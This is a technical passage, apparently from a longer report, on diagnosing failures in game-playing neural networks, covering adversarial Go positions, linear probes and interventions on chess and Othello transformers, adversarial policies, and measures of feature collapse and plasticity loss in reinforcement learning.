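Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 simulations, reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A targeted search for positions that cause failures found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Stockfish also failed every type of check in some positions, so the problem isn't limited to programs like Leela. Passing the checks doesn't show that a player is good, since a program that rated every position as a draw would pass them all.

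### Stones that should not matter

Go allows a similar check, because some stones can be added to a position without making a difference to the game. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games and added either one stone or one of each colour inside territory that one side already controlled. A stone qualified only if it changed the winning chance estimated by KataGo, using 800 simulations, by no more than ten percentage points.

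The program had to choose a good move in the original position. It failed if it then switched, in the altered position, to a move that lowered its winning chance by at least 50 percentage points, even though the original move was still good. Lan and colleagues searched 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games for such failures and counted the search as successful in each game where they found at least one.

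| KataGo's simulations per move | Games with a failure, one added stone | Games with a failure, up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

These percentages are per game, and each game had hundreds of thousands of possible altered positions. With 50 simulations, the attack tested about 90,000 positions per game and succeeded in 13 of the 19 games, or roughly once per 130,000 positions tested. The failures are therefore rare but easy to find with a systematic search. Three amateur players examined a sample and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They recognised all the mistakes that networks made without search, but only 70% of those made with search.

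Lan and colleagues could find bad positions but, unlike the later adversaries of Wang and colleagues, could not steer a program into them during a game.

Many of the failures seem to occur because the network relies too much on the last move. In one example, KataGo could capture a large group of White stones but saved four of its own stones instead. When the input listed a nearby White move as the most recent one, even the network without search chose the capture. Lan and colleagues then averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the same game, each ending with a different move. Against the network without search, this reduced the success rate of attacks that added one stone from 84% to 58%, and of attacks that added up to two from 100% to 89%. Since reordering the moves leaves the stones where they are, at least some of these blunders came from how the network used the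 game's history. The remaining successful attacks could have the same cause, because averaging reduces the last move's influence without removing it. Alternatively, the network may have failed to encode which stones it could capture.

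## Reading the position from the network's internal activity

To find out whether KataGo's network had encoded which stones it could capture on Lan and colleagues' altered boards, a tester has to examine the numbers the network computes while choosing a move. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from this internal activity. If a probe can read the fact in familiar positions but not in unfamiliar ones, the network's representation may have broken down, or only the probe may have failed. Even a probe that succeeds everywhere doesn't show that the network uses the fact it encodes.

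### Building a probe

Karvonen built probes for his move-list chess model. The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the network on many games and record the output of one layer at each position. In Karvonen's model this is a vector A of 512 numbers.
2. Choose a fact that ordinary software can compute from the true position. Karvonen chose the contents of a single square, which have 13 possible values: empty, or one of the twelve kinds of piece.
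3. Fit a table of weights W, with 512 rows and 13 columns, so that softmax(AW) gives the true answer a high probability. Softmax turns the scores s₁ to s₁₃ into probabilities exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j). The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on games that played no part in the fitting. Karvonen fitted on 10,000 games and tested on another 10,000, none of them from the model's training data.
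5. Repeat the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights.
6. Repeat the fitting with shuffled labels, so that each position carries the answer that belongs to another.

Karvonen fitted a separate linear probe, which is a table of weights, for every square and every layer. A linear probe only computes weighted sums, and no weighted sum of the moves in a list gives the position on the board. If the probe succeeds, the network must have done most of the computation that turns the moves into a position. A larger classifier could do some of that computation itself, so its success would be weaker evidence about the network.

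The last two steps guard against probes that score well for reasons other than a learned representation. A probe on the untrained copy can still get many squares right, because random weights pass on traces of the input and many squares are easy to guess. Its score shows what a probe can reach without any learned representation. Shuffled labels test for memorisation. A probe with more weights per answer than training positions can usually fit any labels, so its score on those positions is uninformative. On new positions, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than always giving the most common answer. A higher score suggests a leak between the training and test games, such as the same opening position appearing in both.

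When a player receives the board as input, as AlphaZero does, a probe for where the pieces stand would only read back that input. The tester has to probe for a derived feature instead, such as whether a piece is pinned, and then fit the same kind of probe directly to the input for comparison. Only the difference between the two probes' scores reflects what the network has computed.

### What 99.6% of squares amounts to

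Karvonen's best probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe of the same network with random weights. The second figure is high partly because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty. If we use 74.7% as the chance rate in the formula for oracle-match rates, the trained network scores (0.996 − 0.747) / (1 − 0.747) = 0.98 out of 1.

A board has 64 squares, though, and misreading one can change the right move. If errors on different squares were independent, the probe would get the whole board right in 0.996⁶⁴, or about 77%, of positions. They probably aren't independent, because a misplaced bishop makes two squares wrong, the one it stands on and the one where the probe puts it. If all errors came in such pairs, about 87% of boards would be correct. Whatever the pattern, the probe averages 64 × 0.004 = 0.256 errors per board, so at least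 74% of boards must have none. The probe for Karvonen's smaller, eight-layer model scored 99.1% per square, which would give about 56% of whole boards correct if errors were independent.

The larger model makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, so most of the misread boards did not lead to an illegal move. We can't tell from probe accuracy alone whether the wrong squares had no bearing on the move or the probe misread a board that the network had encoded correctly.

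A perfect score on all 64 squares would still omit facts that the legal moves depend on, such as castling rights and whose turn it is. Walker and Lyons count an answer as correct only if all 75 labels are right, including 11 for facts of this kind. Their measure is stricter, but it applies to networks that learned to report the board. A network trained only to predict moves may encode less.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In Karvonen's eight-layer model the probe was most accurate at layer 6, while the 16-layer model didn't reach comparable accuracy until layer 12. A probe on an early layer can fail because the network hasn't yet computed the board state, so a tester should try every layer before concluding that a fact is missing.

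### Othello-GPT and its many local rules

This line of work began with Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2023. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe it as an eight-layer network with 25 million weights, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict each move from the moves before it. In Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter many squares. Li and colleagues recovered the board with a non-linear probe, but their linear probes failed. They also used the non-linear probe to edit the network's internal board, and the network then made moves that were legal on the edited board.

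Nanda and colleagues, also in 2023, found that a linear probe works if it classifies each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or if neither of these is true. This is a parity problem, like those in Nim, and no weighted sum of the two facts can solve it. The first linear probes failed because they classified discs as black or white, while the network encoded the board relative to the player to move. Following this finding, Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's moves and Black's.

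These successes came from a network trained on random games. The same techniques gave poor results on a version trained on about 133,000 human games. Karvonen suspected that this was too little data, and the board position can be read from his chess model, which was trained on 120 times as many human games.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that a linear probe can read the board even from an Othello-GPT with a single layer. Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT probably updates its internal board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, although they could not rule out a general procedure working alongside them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) followed this up by fitting a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to the network's individual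 neurons. For chess, Mei (2025) proposed an algorithm by which a network might build its internal board in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*.

If Lin and colleagues are right, an unfamiliar position could cause the network's rules for one corner of the board to fail while the rest still work. An average would hide this, because a probe that always gets one square wrong and the other 63 right still scores 98.4%. A tester should therefore report errors square by square and look especially at the squares the blundered move depended on.

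### Moving the probe to unfamiliar positions

Once the probe works on familiar positions, the tester applies it to unfamiliar ones without changing the probe's weights. Karvonen reports his board probe's accuracy only for ordinary human games, so we don't know whether his model still tracked the board after the random openings that sharply reduced its win rate. But lower probe accuracy in those games would not by itself have shown that the model had lost track of the board.

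Suppose a probe for a yes-or-no fact outputs yes whenever w·a + b > 0, where a is the network's activity. Suppose also every unfamiliar position adds the same vector δ to that activity, regardless of the fact. Every score then shifts by w·δ. If the shift is large and positive, the probe always outputs yes, even though the activity still separates the two kinds of position just as well. Changing b alone would repair the probe.

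To check for this, the tester refits the probe on some of the unfamiliar games and tests it on the others. If accuracy recovers, the network still encodes the fact, and the low accuracy came from the original probe. If accuracy stays low at every layer, the fact is no longer linearly readable, as we would expect after a breakdown. Because refitting on a small sample also lowers accuracy, the tester should fit another probe on the same number of familiar positions for comparison. The tester should also fit a new probe to the untrained network, since the contents of an unfamiliar board may be easier or harder to guess.

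Even if a new probe recovers the fact, the network may still fail to use it. Its later layers learned to use the fact in the form it took during training, so if the activity has shifted, they may decode it incorrectly, as the old probe did.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this test on Ruoss and colleagues' largest network. They used standard chess positions to fit probes for six strategic concepts, then applied the probes to 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions. One concept was the knight outpost, an advanced square from which enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away. The table gives the accuracy of two types of linear probe for this concept.

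| Fitted on | Tested on | Sparse concept vector | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Standard chess | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Standard chess | Chess960 | 72.4% | 67.9% |
| Chess960 | Chess960 | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| Both | Both | 82.2% | 78.1% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and not on abstract concepts, but the fall in accuracy on Chess960 could come from the network, the probes or the labels. Refitting the probes on Chess960 didn't restore the original accuracy, which seems to support their conclusion. However, the refitted logistic probe did nine points worse than the one carried over from standard chess, on the same kind of positions. The network's activity must therefore contain information that the refitted probe missed, most likely because it had only 40 positions for each concept and 1,024 numbers to weigh in each position.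 Accuracy recovered in the combined test, but this doesn't help identify the cause because that test mixes familiar and unfamiliar positions.

These probes were also most accurate in the network's early layers, reaching up to 85%, and their accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift away from human concepts. But early layers are close to the input, so a probe there may be detecting typical arrangements of pieces directly. Comparison with a probe fitted to the raw board would show how much of the 85% came from the network's processing.

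### Facts that the network encodes and doesn't use

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela Chess Zero's network represents future best moves internally, and that its output depends heavily on them in some positions. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in the same network, the correct solution to a puzzle can appear in the early layers and then be overridden by learned preferences in later ones. A probe on an early layer would then find the right move even though the network recommends a wrong one, which counts as weak play under the definitions used here.

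Balogh and Jelasity looked for a similar disconnection in their move-list networks. They built an opponent that always plays the legal move that makes a probe's reading of the board least accurate. If a network relied on the board that the probe reads, this opponent should often force it into illegal moves. Against the network trained on 16 million human games, it did so in only about 6% of games, compared with 11% for random moves and 29% for an opponent that played the network's own most likely moves.

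Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether each illegal move that this opponent forced the network to make would have been legal on the probe's version of the board. Only 19% of the moves would have been legal there, and the other 81% were illegal on both boards. They conclude that the probed board plays no causal role in most of their 24 networks.

That conclusion is too strong, because their probes read only the last layer. By then the network may have finished using the board to choose its move, and the board information that remains could be a by-product. They also found that the change in activity that would most improve the probe is nearly perpendicular to the one that would most improve the move prediction, but in 768 dimensions two random directions are nearly perpendicular too.

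### Deleting a piece from the internal board

A more direct way to test whether a network uses a fact is an intervention, a deliberate change to its internal activity. Karvonen's takes the form

x′ = x + αp,

where x is the activity, p is a direction taken from the probe and α sets the size and sign of the change. He later used the same kind of addition to insert a skill vector, which alters how well the model plays.

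In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and erased it from the internal board. To erase a white pawn on c2, for example, he subtracted a multiple of the probe's "my pawn" weights for that square. He did not change the list of moves in the input. He then sampled five moves from the model and checked whether they would be legal on a real board without the erased piece.

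Without the edit, 40.5% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on the altered board, because it often output moves for the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0%.

The results on the original board suggest that the edit emptied the pawn's square in the model's internal board, rather than just discouraging moves with that pawn. After the edit, 92.0% of moves were legal without the pawn, but only 85.4% were legal with it. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore possible only because the pawn was gone, as when another piece moved onto its square. However, the edit also made the model's other pawns less distinct when Karvonen applied the probe again.

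Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the test on a 12-layer network trained on 94 million human games. They also tried edits based on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the first network's activity from a few features in a large set. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one clear concept, which would allow more precise edits.

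| Network and edit | Legal on altered board, no edit | Legal on altered board, after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, 8 layers, probe | 41.0% | 90.4% |
| Karvonen, 16 layers, probe | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| Davis and colleagues, probe | 41.0% | 88.8% |
| Davis and colleagues, sparse autoencoder | 41.0% | About 41% |

Karvonen counted sampled moves, whereas Davis and colleagues added up the probability that the network gave to legal continuations. The sparse autoencoder's success rate of 41% is the same as the network's score without any edit. The network puts about 60% of its probability on its top move, which becomes illegal when the piece is removed, and the remaining 41% or so was already on legal moves. Over some 400,000 trials, the autoencoder edits had a statistically detectable effect, but it was too small to matter.

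Davis and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length as the probe edits. The network's first choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% after a probe edit, so the probe edits changed the choice because of their direction, not their size. When the researchers replaced the activity with activity from slightly later in the same game, only 62% of the probability went to moves that were legal in the later position, even though the replacement came from a real board.

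The probes read the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8, but edits to the network's representation of the board worked best between layers 3 and 7 and became less effective after that. Davis and colleagues suggest that late edits fail because the network has already used the representation by then. If so, the last layer, where Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes, is a poor place to test whether the representation has a causal role.

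Their network also passed a version of the consistency test. Different move lists that led to the same board produced more similar activity than randomly chosen lists, and the difference grew with depth. But lists that lead to the same board tend to share many moves, which would make their activity similar even without a representation of the board. A fairer comparison would use lists that share just as many moves but end on different boards.

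### Pins and a placebo

Deleting a piece changes what is on the board, but the diagnosis often depends on derived features such as pins, for which the evidence from interventions is less reassuring. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues encodes and uses pins against the king.

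A linear probe identified pins much better than three baseline probes, which were fitted to the raw board, an untrained network and random labels. This is good evidence, by the standards of probing, that the network computes pins. The study then calculated the average difference in activity between positions with and without a pin, and shifted the network's activity in that direction. This often moved the network's predicted winning chances into a different range.

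The experiment also included a placebo, a direction for the broader fact that a king stands in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen. This is true in every pin, but also in many positions without one. At the same strength, the placebo direction changed the predictions more than the pin direction did, although the two were nearly perpendicular. So the pin direction's effect doesn't show that the network uses pins in particular to evaluate positions.

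The network's recommended move also rarely changed, even when its predicted winning chances did. The network plays the move it rates highest, so an edit that lowers every move's value by the same amount makes the position look worse without changing the choice. If the network used the pin in the example of the pinned knight, erasing the pin should lower the value of taking the pawn that the knight appears to guard and leave the values of most other moves unchanged.

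These results don't show that the network ignores pins. The average difference may be a poor direction for changing them, and the best layer for the probe was again different from the best layer for the edit. The same was true of a much smaller network with 9 million weights. The study does show that a successful probe and a large change in the output are not enough, even together, to establish that a network uses a feature. An experiment that edits a derived feature needs at least the following controls.

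- An edit of the same size in a random direction, to measure the effect of any disturbance.
- An edit of the same size along a related fact that should not produce the predicted change. The random control that Davis and colleagues used can't replace this, because a random direction probably doesn't correspond to anything the network uses.
- A count of changed moves as well as changed evaluations.
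- The score with no edit, without which 41% would look like a partial success.
- Separate positions for choosing the layer and strength. Karvonen tried a range of settings and reports the best result for each model, so his 92% is probably a little high.

### Unusual activity under an adversarial opponent

Probes need a fact to look for, and sometimes the tester doesn't know which fact has failed. An alternative is to measure whether the activity as a whole looks unusual. Cao and colleagues did this for Othello-GPT by measuring how far its activity moves from one turn to the next,

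d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖,

where z_t is the activity after move t. When they put an illegal move into the game record, the steps from that move onward tended to be shorter than the steps before it. A score based on this difference ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using features from a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. The signal is real but too weak to diagnose a single game, and Cao and colleagues make no claim that the shorter steps cause anything.

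In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied unusual internal activity in players that were losing to adversaries. In You Shall Not Pass, one of their games between simulated robots, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, and each adversary had trained for only 20 million. The adversarial blocker never stands up but lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

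To measure how unusual the victims' activity was, Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 numbers from the victim's network at each of 20,000 time steps against a normal opponent. They then fitted a density model,

p(a) = Σ π_k N(a; μ_k, Σ_k),

which is a weighted sum of 20 bell-shaped clusters. Activity a that rarely occurs against the normal opponent gets a low p(a). Adversaries produced the lowest densities of any opponent, which fits the idea that they push the network into states it never learned to handle.

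However, opponents that moved at random produced densities almost as low, and in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests they won less than 1% of games. Among the humanoid sumo wrestlers, even normal opponents that the model had not been fitted to looked as unfamiliar as random ones. Low density therefore shows that the activity is new, but a network can handle a great deal of new activity without losing. (A loss of variety across all inputs calls for different measurements, such as the rank of the activity and the number of inactive units.)

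In a second, more informative experiment, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the victim by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table gives the share of games the blocker won in You Shall Not Pass.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did much worse against a normal blocker, but its win rate against the adversary rose from 14% to 99%. Seeing the adversary's body therefore made the runner fall. The adversary was not winning by physical obstruction, since it behaved the same way in both conditions, and the runner had not lost its ability to run.

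The result traces the cause to one part of the input, but it is consistent with both weak play and a broken representation. The adversary's strange posture may have corrupted the network's encoding of something else, such as the runner's own balance. Or the network may have encoded everything correctly and still responded badly to an opponent lying on the ground. It could help to fit a probe for the runner's balance in games against normal blockers, then test and refit it against the adversary.

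## Detecting loss of features during training

In You Shall Not Pass, the runner won almost every game once it could no longer see the adversary, so its network had kept its general ability. In training-time collapse, the network loses that ability, even in familiar positions. The features it computes from different positions become so alike that its output can hardly differ between them. More training does little to fix this because the network also learns more slowly. A tester can detect this failure by measuring the features as a whole throughout training.

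### Why reinforcement learning is prone to it

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of its own actions, the answers the network trains toward change as the program improves, whereas a network learning to recognise photographs trains toward the same answers throughout. A beginner may usually lose from a position that an expert usually wins, so the network has to keep replacing the values it has learned for such positions.

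Many programs also train toward their own estimates, which is known as bootstrapping. DQN, DeepMind's program for Atari video games, estimates the total future reward Q(s,a) of taking action a in state s. Training moves this estimate toward

r + γ · max Q′(s′,a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount slightly below 1, Q′ is a recent copy of the same network, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. If the copy gives two different states nearly the same value, the next round of targets will also hardly distinguish them. The network then has little reason to keep the features that told them apart.

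### Three ways to measure the loss

To compute the effective rank, a tester runs n positions through the network and records the D numbers in its last hidden layer for each. This gives a table Φ with n rows and D columns. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_D measure how much activity lies along each of D perpendicular directions. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the effective rank as

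min { k : (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_D) ≥ 1 − δ },

the smallest number of directions that hold a share 1 − δ of the total. Take δ = 0.1 and singular values of 8, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 10. The largest value holds 80% of the total and the top two hold 90%, so the effective rank is 2. If all five values are 2, any four hold only 80%, so the effective rank is 5.

Papers use the name for different quantities. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) squares the singular values first, which would reduce the first example's rank to 1. *Plasticine* (2025), a toolkit for studying these failures, uses exp(−Σ p log p), where p is each value's share of the total. That gives 2.1 for the first example and 5 for the second. None of these versions would change if every singular value shrank a thousandfold, although the features would have almost vanished. *Understanding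 and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) therefore counts the singular values above a fixed threshold.

A tester can also count inactive units. A common kind of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If this happens in every position, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect its output, so training can't reactivate it. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide each unit's average absolute activity by the average for its layer, and call the unit dormant if the result is at or below a threshold τ. In a layer of four units with average activities of 4, 3.9, 0.1 and 0, the layer average is 2 and the scores are 2, 1.95, 0.05 and 0. Two units are dormant at τ = 0.1, and one at τ = 0.

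The most direct test is to measure how well the network can still learn. Lyle and colleagues use the outputs of a second network with random weights as targets. They train a copy of the saved player for 50,000 steps to reproduce these targets, then measure the remaining error. If the error is higher for later versions of the player, the player has capacity loss. Many papers use the broader term plasticity loss for a declining ability to learn. The targets have to be unrelated to the player's usual ones because, in a game where rewards are rare, a network that outputs zero everywhere would fit the usual ones almost perfectly.

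### The main experiments on Atari games

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on recorded Atari games and found that the effective rank fell after an initial period of learning. The last hidden layer had 512 units, but often only 20 to 100 directions remained active by the end of training. Scores also generally fell. Four times as much recorded data didn't prevent the decline. When DQN collected its own data, more training steps per step of play made the decline worse.

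Their control experiments suggest that bootstrapping is the cause. When they gave the network new random weights before each round of fitting, so that it could not carry over any damage, the rank still collapsed. The rank did not collapse when they trained the network on the total rewards that followed each recorded state, with none of its own estimates in the targets.

To test the effect of changing targets without a game, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using 30 sets of random targets one after another. Small networks got worse at fitting each new set, while networks with about a million weights got better. In most Atari games, later saved versions of DQN and two of its successors were modestly worse at fitting random targets than earlier ones. Their feature rank fell consistently only in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

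Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in DQN rose steadily during training. To find out why, they trained a network to classify photographs. The number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time they shuffled them. Dormant units also increased when DQN learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but decreased when they fixed the targets too. Changes in the targets therefore seem to matter more than changes in the positions.

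Dormant units mostly stayed dormant, and removing them did not lower DQN's score. But having many of them seemed to hurt further learning. When Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN network with many dormant units to imitate a stronger player, it got worse, while a new network kept improving.

Sokar and colleagues recycle dormant units by periodically giving each one new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, which barely changes the network's output. DQN normally makes one update per four steps of play. When they raised this to as many as two updates per step, its performance across 17 games collapsed, but DQN with recycling benefited from the extra updates. This is better evidence than a correlation that dormant units cause poor performance, although new weights might also help for reasons unrelated to dormancy.

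### How features and updates fail together

PPO, the method Singh used in Territory Paint Wars, uses clipping to limit sudden changes. It compares each action's new probability with its old one and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Moalla and colleagues asked why clipping fails to prevent collapse.

Clipping limits each position separately, so it works well only if an update for one position has little effect on others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one feature remains, with value 1 in position x and 2 in position y. The player has two actions, each with probability 0.5, and training favours the first in both positions. With ε = 0.2, the first action's probability should not exceed 0.6 in either position. Position y reaches this limit first and stops producing updates. Updates for x continue until it reaches 0.6 too, and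 because they act through the same feature, they also raise the probability in y to about 0.69.

Poor features weaken the clipping, which allows oversized updates that can damage the features further. By then the network has lost much of its ability to learn, so it can't recover.

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks, with five runs per setting. Feature rank fell in five of the games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups (each task was run with two types of unit). Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks, so a falling rank did not always lead to collapse. Training for more passes over each batch of play made the collapse happen sooner.

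In the collapsed networks, every unit in the last hidden layer was inactive, and the player chose its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. A tester who watches only for an overly predictable policy would miss this. Checking whether the action probabilities still vary between states is more useful.

They also tried penalising changes in the inputs to the network's hidden units from one batch to the next. This reduced the number of inactive units, raised the rank and prevented the collapse in two Atari games. The updates also stayed closer to the clipping limits. Because the penalty improved both the features and the updates, the result supports the proposed loop but doesn't show which fault starts it. The networks were fairly small and had no normalisation layers, which rescale activity inside many modern networks, so larger networks may behave differently.

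### Does a low rank predict poor play?

In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) object that rank can be a misleading guide to performance. They trained players on recorded games, mostly with DQN. When they used one method with small batches and varied only the learning rate, players with higher ranks scored better. When they included more kinds of network and a much wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. For example, changing the type of unit could raise the rank without improving the score.

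They also found that a fall in rank can be part of normal learning. Early in training, the rank dropped to a minimum while the network learned simple behaviour. It then rose as the network learned more complex behaviour, and only in some runs did it fall again as performance declined. Stopping training at the first drop would therefore often discard a network that was learning normally.

Lyle and colleagues had made the more limited claim that a player needs sufficient feature rank to make progress, but that this rank does not guarantee it. On hard Atari games, players with low feature rank scored less than half the human average, while those with high rank tended to do better. In a version of Pong with rarer rewards, one player started to learn only after its features had recovered from a collapse.

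Moalla and colleagues, including Gulcehre, offer a partial answer. They found no significant relationship between rank and clipping failures while the features were rich, but a clear one when the rank was very low. On Atari, the trouble seemed to start at single-digit ranks, so a fall from 100 to 4 is alarming even though one from 200 to 100 may mean little. They suggest the threshold may be related to the number of actions. If so, it could be much higher in Go, where a player chooses among up to 361 points.

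*PRIME* (2026), on controlling drones that provide emergency communications, supports the objection to comparing ranks across methods. A standard multi-agent version of PPO ended with 40% to 45% of its units dormant, while the proposed method ended with 10% to 18%. Yet the PPO version had a higher effective rank, 9 to 10 compared with about 7, and its decisions were no better. The paper attributes the higher rank to noise from dormant units, which is plausible but unproven. Rank is more informative when a tester tracks it in one network through training and checks it against other measures.

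### Newer measures

Activity alone can be a poor guide to whether a unit is still learning. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes units that get stuck near their maximum output and barely respond to training. The dormancy score misses them because they are highly active. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) scores each unit by its gradient, which measures how strongly the training error depends on that unit's output. The paper proves that a silent unit also has a zero gradient, so the new score catches every silent unit as well as some active ones that have stopped learning.

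*Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reports that, in multi-agent StarCraft, existing repair methods worked better when they targeted what it calls stagnant units rather than dormant ones. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large, fully connected networks developed more dormant units and much smaller gradients late in training, but that equally large networks with many connections removed mostly avoided these problems.

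A network can also learn more slowly while all its units remain active. *SingularClip* (2026) describes how this happens when weights grow during training. If doubling all of a network's weights leaves its output unchanged, it also halves the gradients, so each update has less effect. The paper expresses this as an effective learning rate of α/‖θ‖, where α is the chosen learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights.

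No single measure has explained every case of plasticity loss. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that inactive units, falling rank and shrinking updates each failed to account for the loss in at least one of the settings it tested. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) says that most remedies still do not explain why the loss occurs.

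### What is known about self-play on board games

Published measurements of effective rank or inactive units in self-play on board games are hard to find. The closest recent evidence comes from *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), which studied UniZero, a planning program that learned several Atari games at once. The network's effective rank fell as performance collapsed. However, Atari has no opponent, and learning several games together puts extra demands on a network.

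AlphaZero may be less prone to losing features than DQN because its value network trains on the results of finished games, which contain no bootstrapped estimates. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, targets of this kind prevented the rank from collapsing, but they came from a fixed policy, whereas AlphaZero's play keeps changing. AlphaZero trains on a queue in which newer games replace older ones (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021), so the typical result from a given position can change. Its policy network also trains on the output of a search guided by AlphaZero's own estimates.

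Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found a possible case of feature loss in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. AlphaZero players got stronger with larger networks up to a certain size, then got weaker. In the largest network, the error on early-game positions first fell, then rose late in training, while the error on late-game positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that early positions changed value as the players improved, and that this produced dormant units and reduced the network's capacity. The role of dormant units is a hypothesis based on work by Sokar and colleagues, not on a count of such units in the Oware networks.

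The pattern also doesn't look like a general collapse, which should have harmed the endgames too. Endgame positions recur often in Oware because few seeds remain, so the network may have used more of its capacity for them. The collapse in results in Territory Paint Wars also need not mean that features were lost, since Singh's agents may only have specialised in beating each other.

### A monitoring routine

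At regular intervals, say every 1,000 games, the tester saves the network and logs the following.

- Effective rank, the share of inactive units and the variation in move probabilities, all on a fixed set of several thousand familiar positions. The set needs more positions than the last hidden layer has units, because the rank can't exceed either number.
- The same measures on positions from the latest games. If the rank falls only there, the games have become less varied, and the network may be unharmed.
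- The error after fitting random targets for a fixed number of steps, compared with a new network of the same design.
- The size of the weights and gradients.
- Move accuracy on familiar early and late positions, graded by a solver or a strong independent engine.
- Win rates against opponents that never change: a random player, several saved versions from earlier in training, and an outside program at a fixed setting. About 400 games per opponent give a margin of roughly five percentage points.

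The tester should play some of these games without search, because search can hide a weakening network. The win rate against the current training partner is also worth logging, but only to compare with the other win rates.

| Features on fixed positions | Fitting random targets | Play | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank dips early, then recovers | Steady | Improving | Normal learning |
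| Rank low but steady | Steady | Improving | A low rank that does no harm |
| Rank falls very low, inactive units increase | Much worse | Worse against all fixed opponents and in familiar positions | Training-time collapse |
| Steady | Worse | No longer improving | Plasticity loss without feature collapse; check the weights and gradients |
| Steady | Steady | Level with the partner, worse against fixed opponents | Specialisation in one opponent |
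| Steady | Steady | Good except in one kind of position | Weak play or representation breakdown in those positions |

These interpretations are tentative, particularly for board games, where nobody has established how low a rank is dangerous. If the curves suggest a collapse, the tester can train a new network from random weights on the same stored games and give the old network the same amount of further training. If the new network soon predicts moves and results better than the old one, the old weights are probably at fault. If it does no better, resetting inactive units is unlikely to help, and the cause may be the games or the network's design. The comparison is less reliable for players that bootstrap, because the training targets include the old network's estimates and the new network can learn their errors.

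## Experiments that decide between weak play and a broken representation

If a network's features stay varied and its ordinary play stays strong, but it keeps failing in one kind of position, training-time collapse can't explain the failure. The main candidates are then weak play and representation breakdown. A probe may not tell them apart, because it can fail on unfamiliar positions even when the network's representation is intact. The tester needs an experiment in which the two faults would produce different results.

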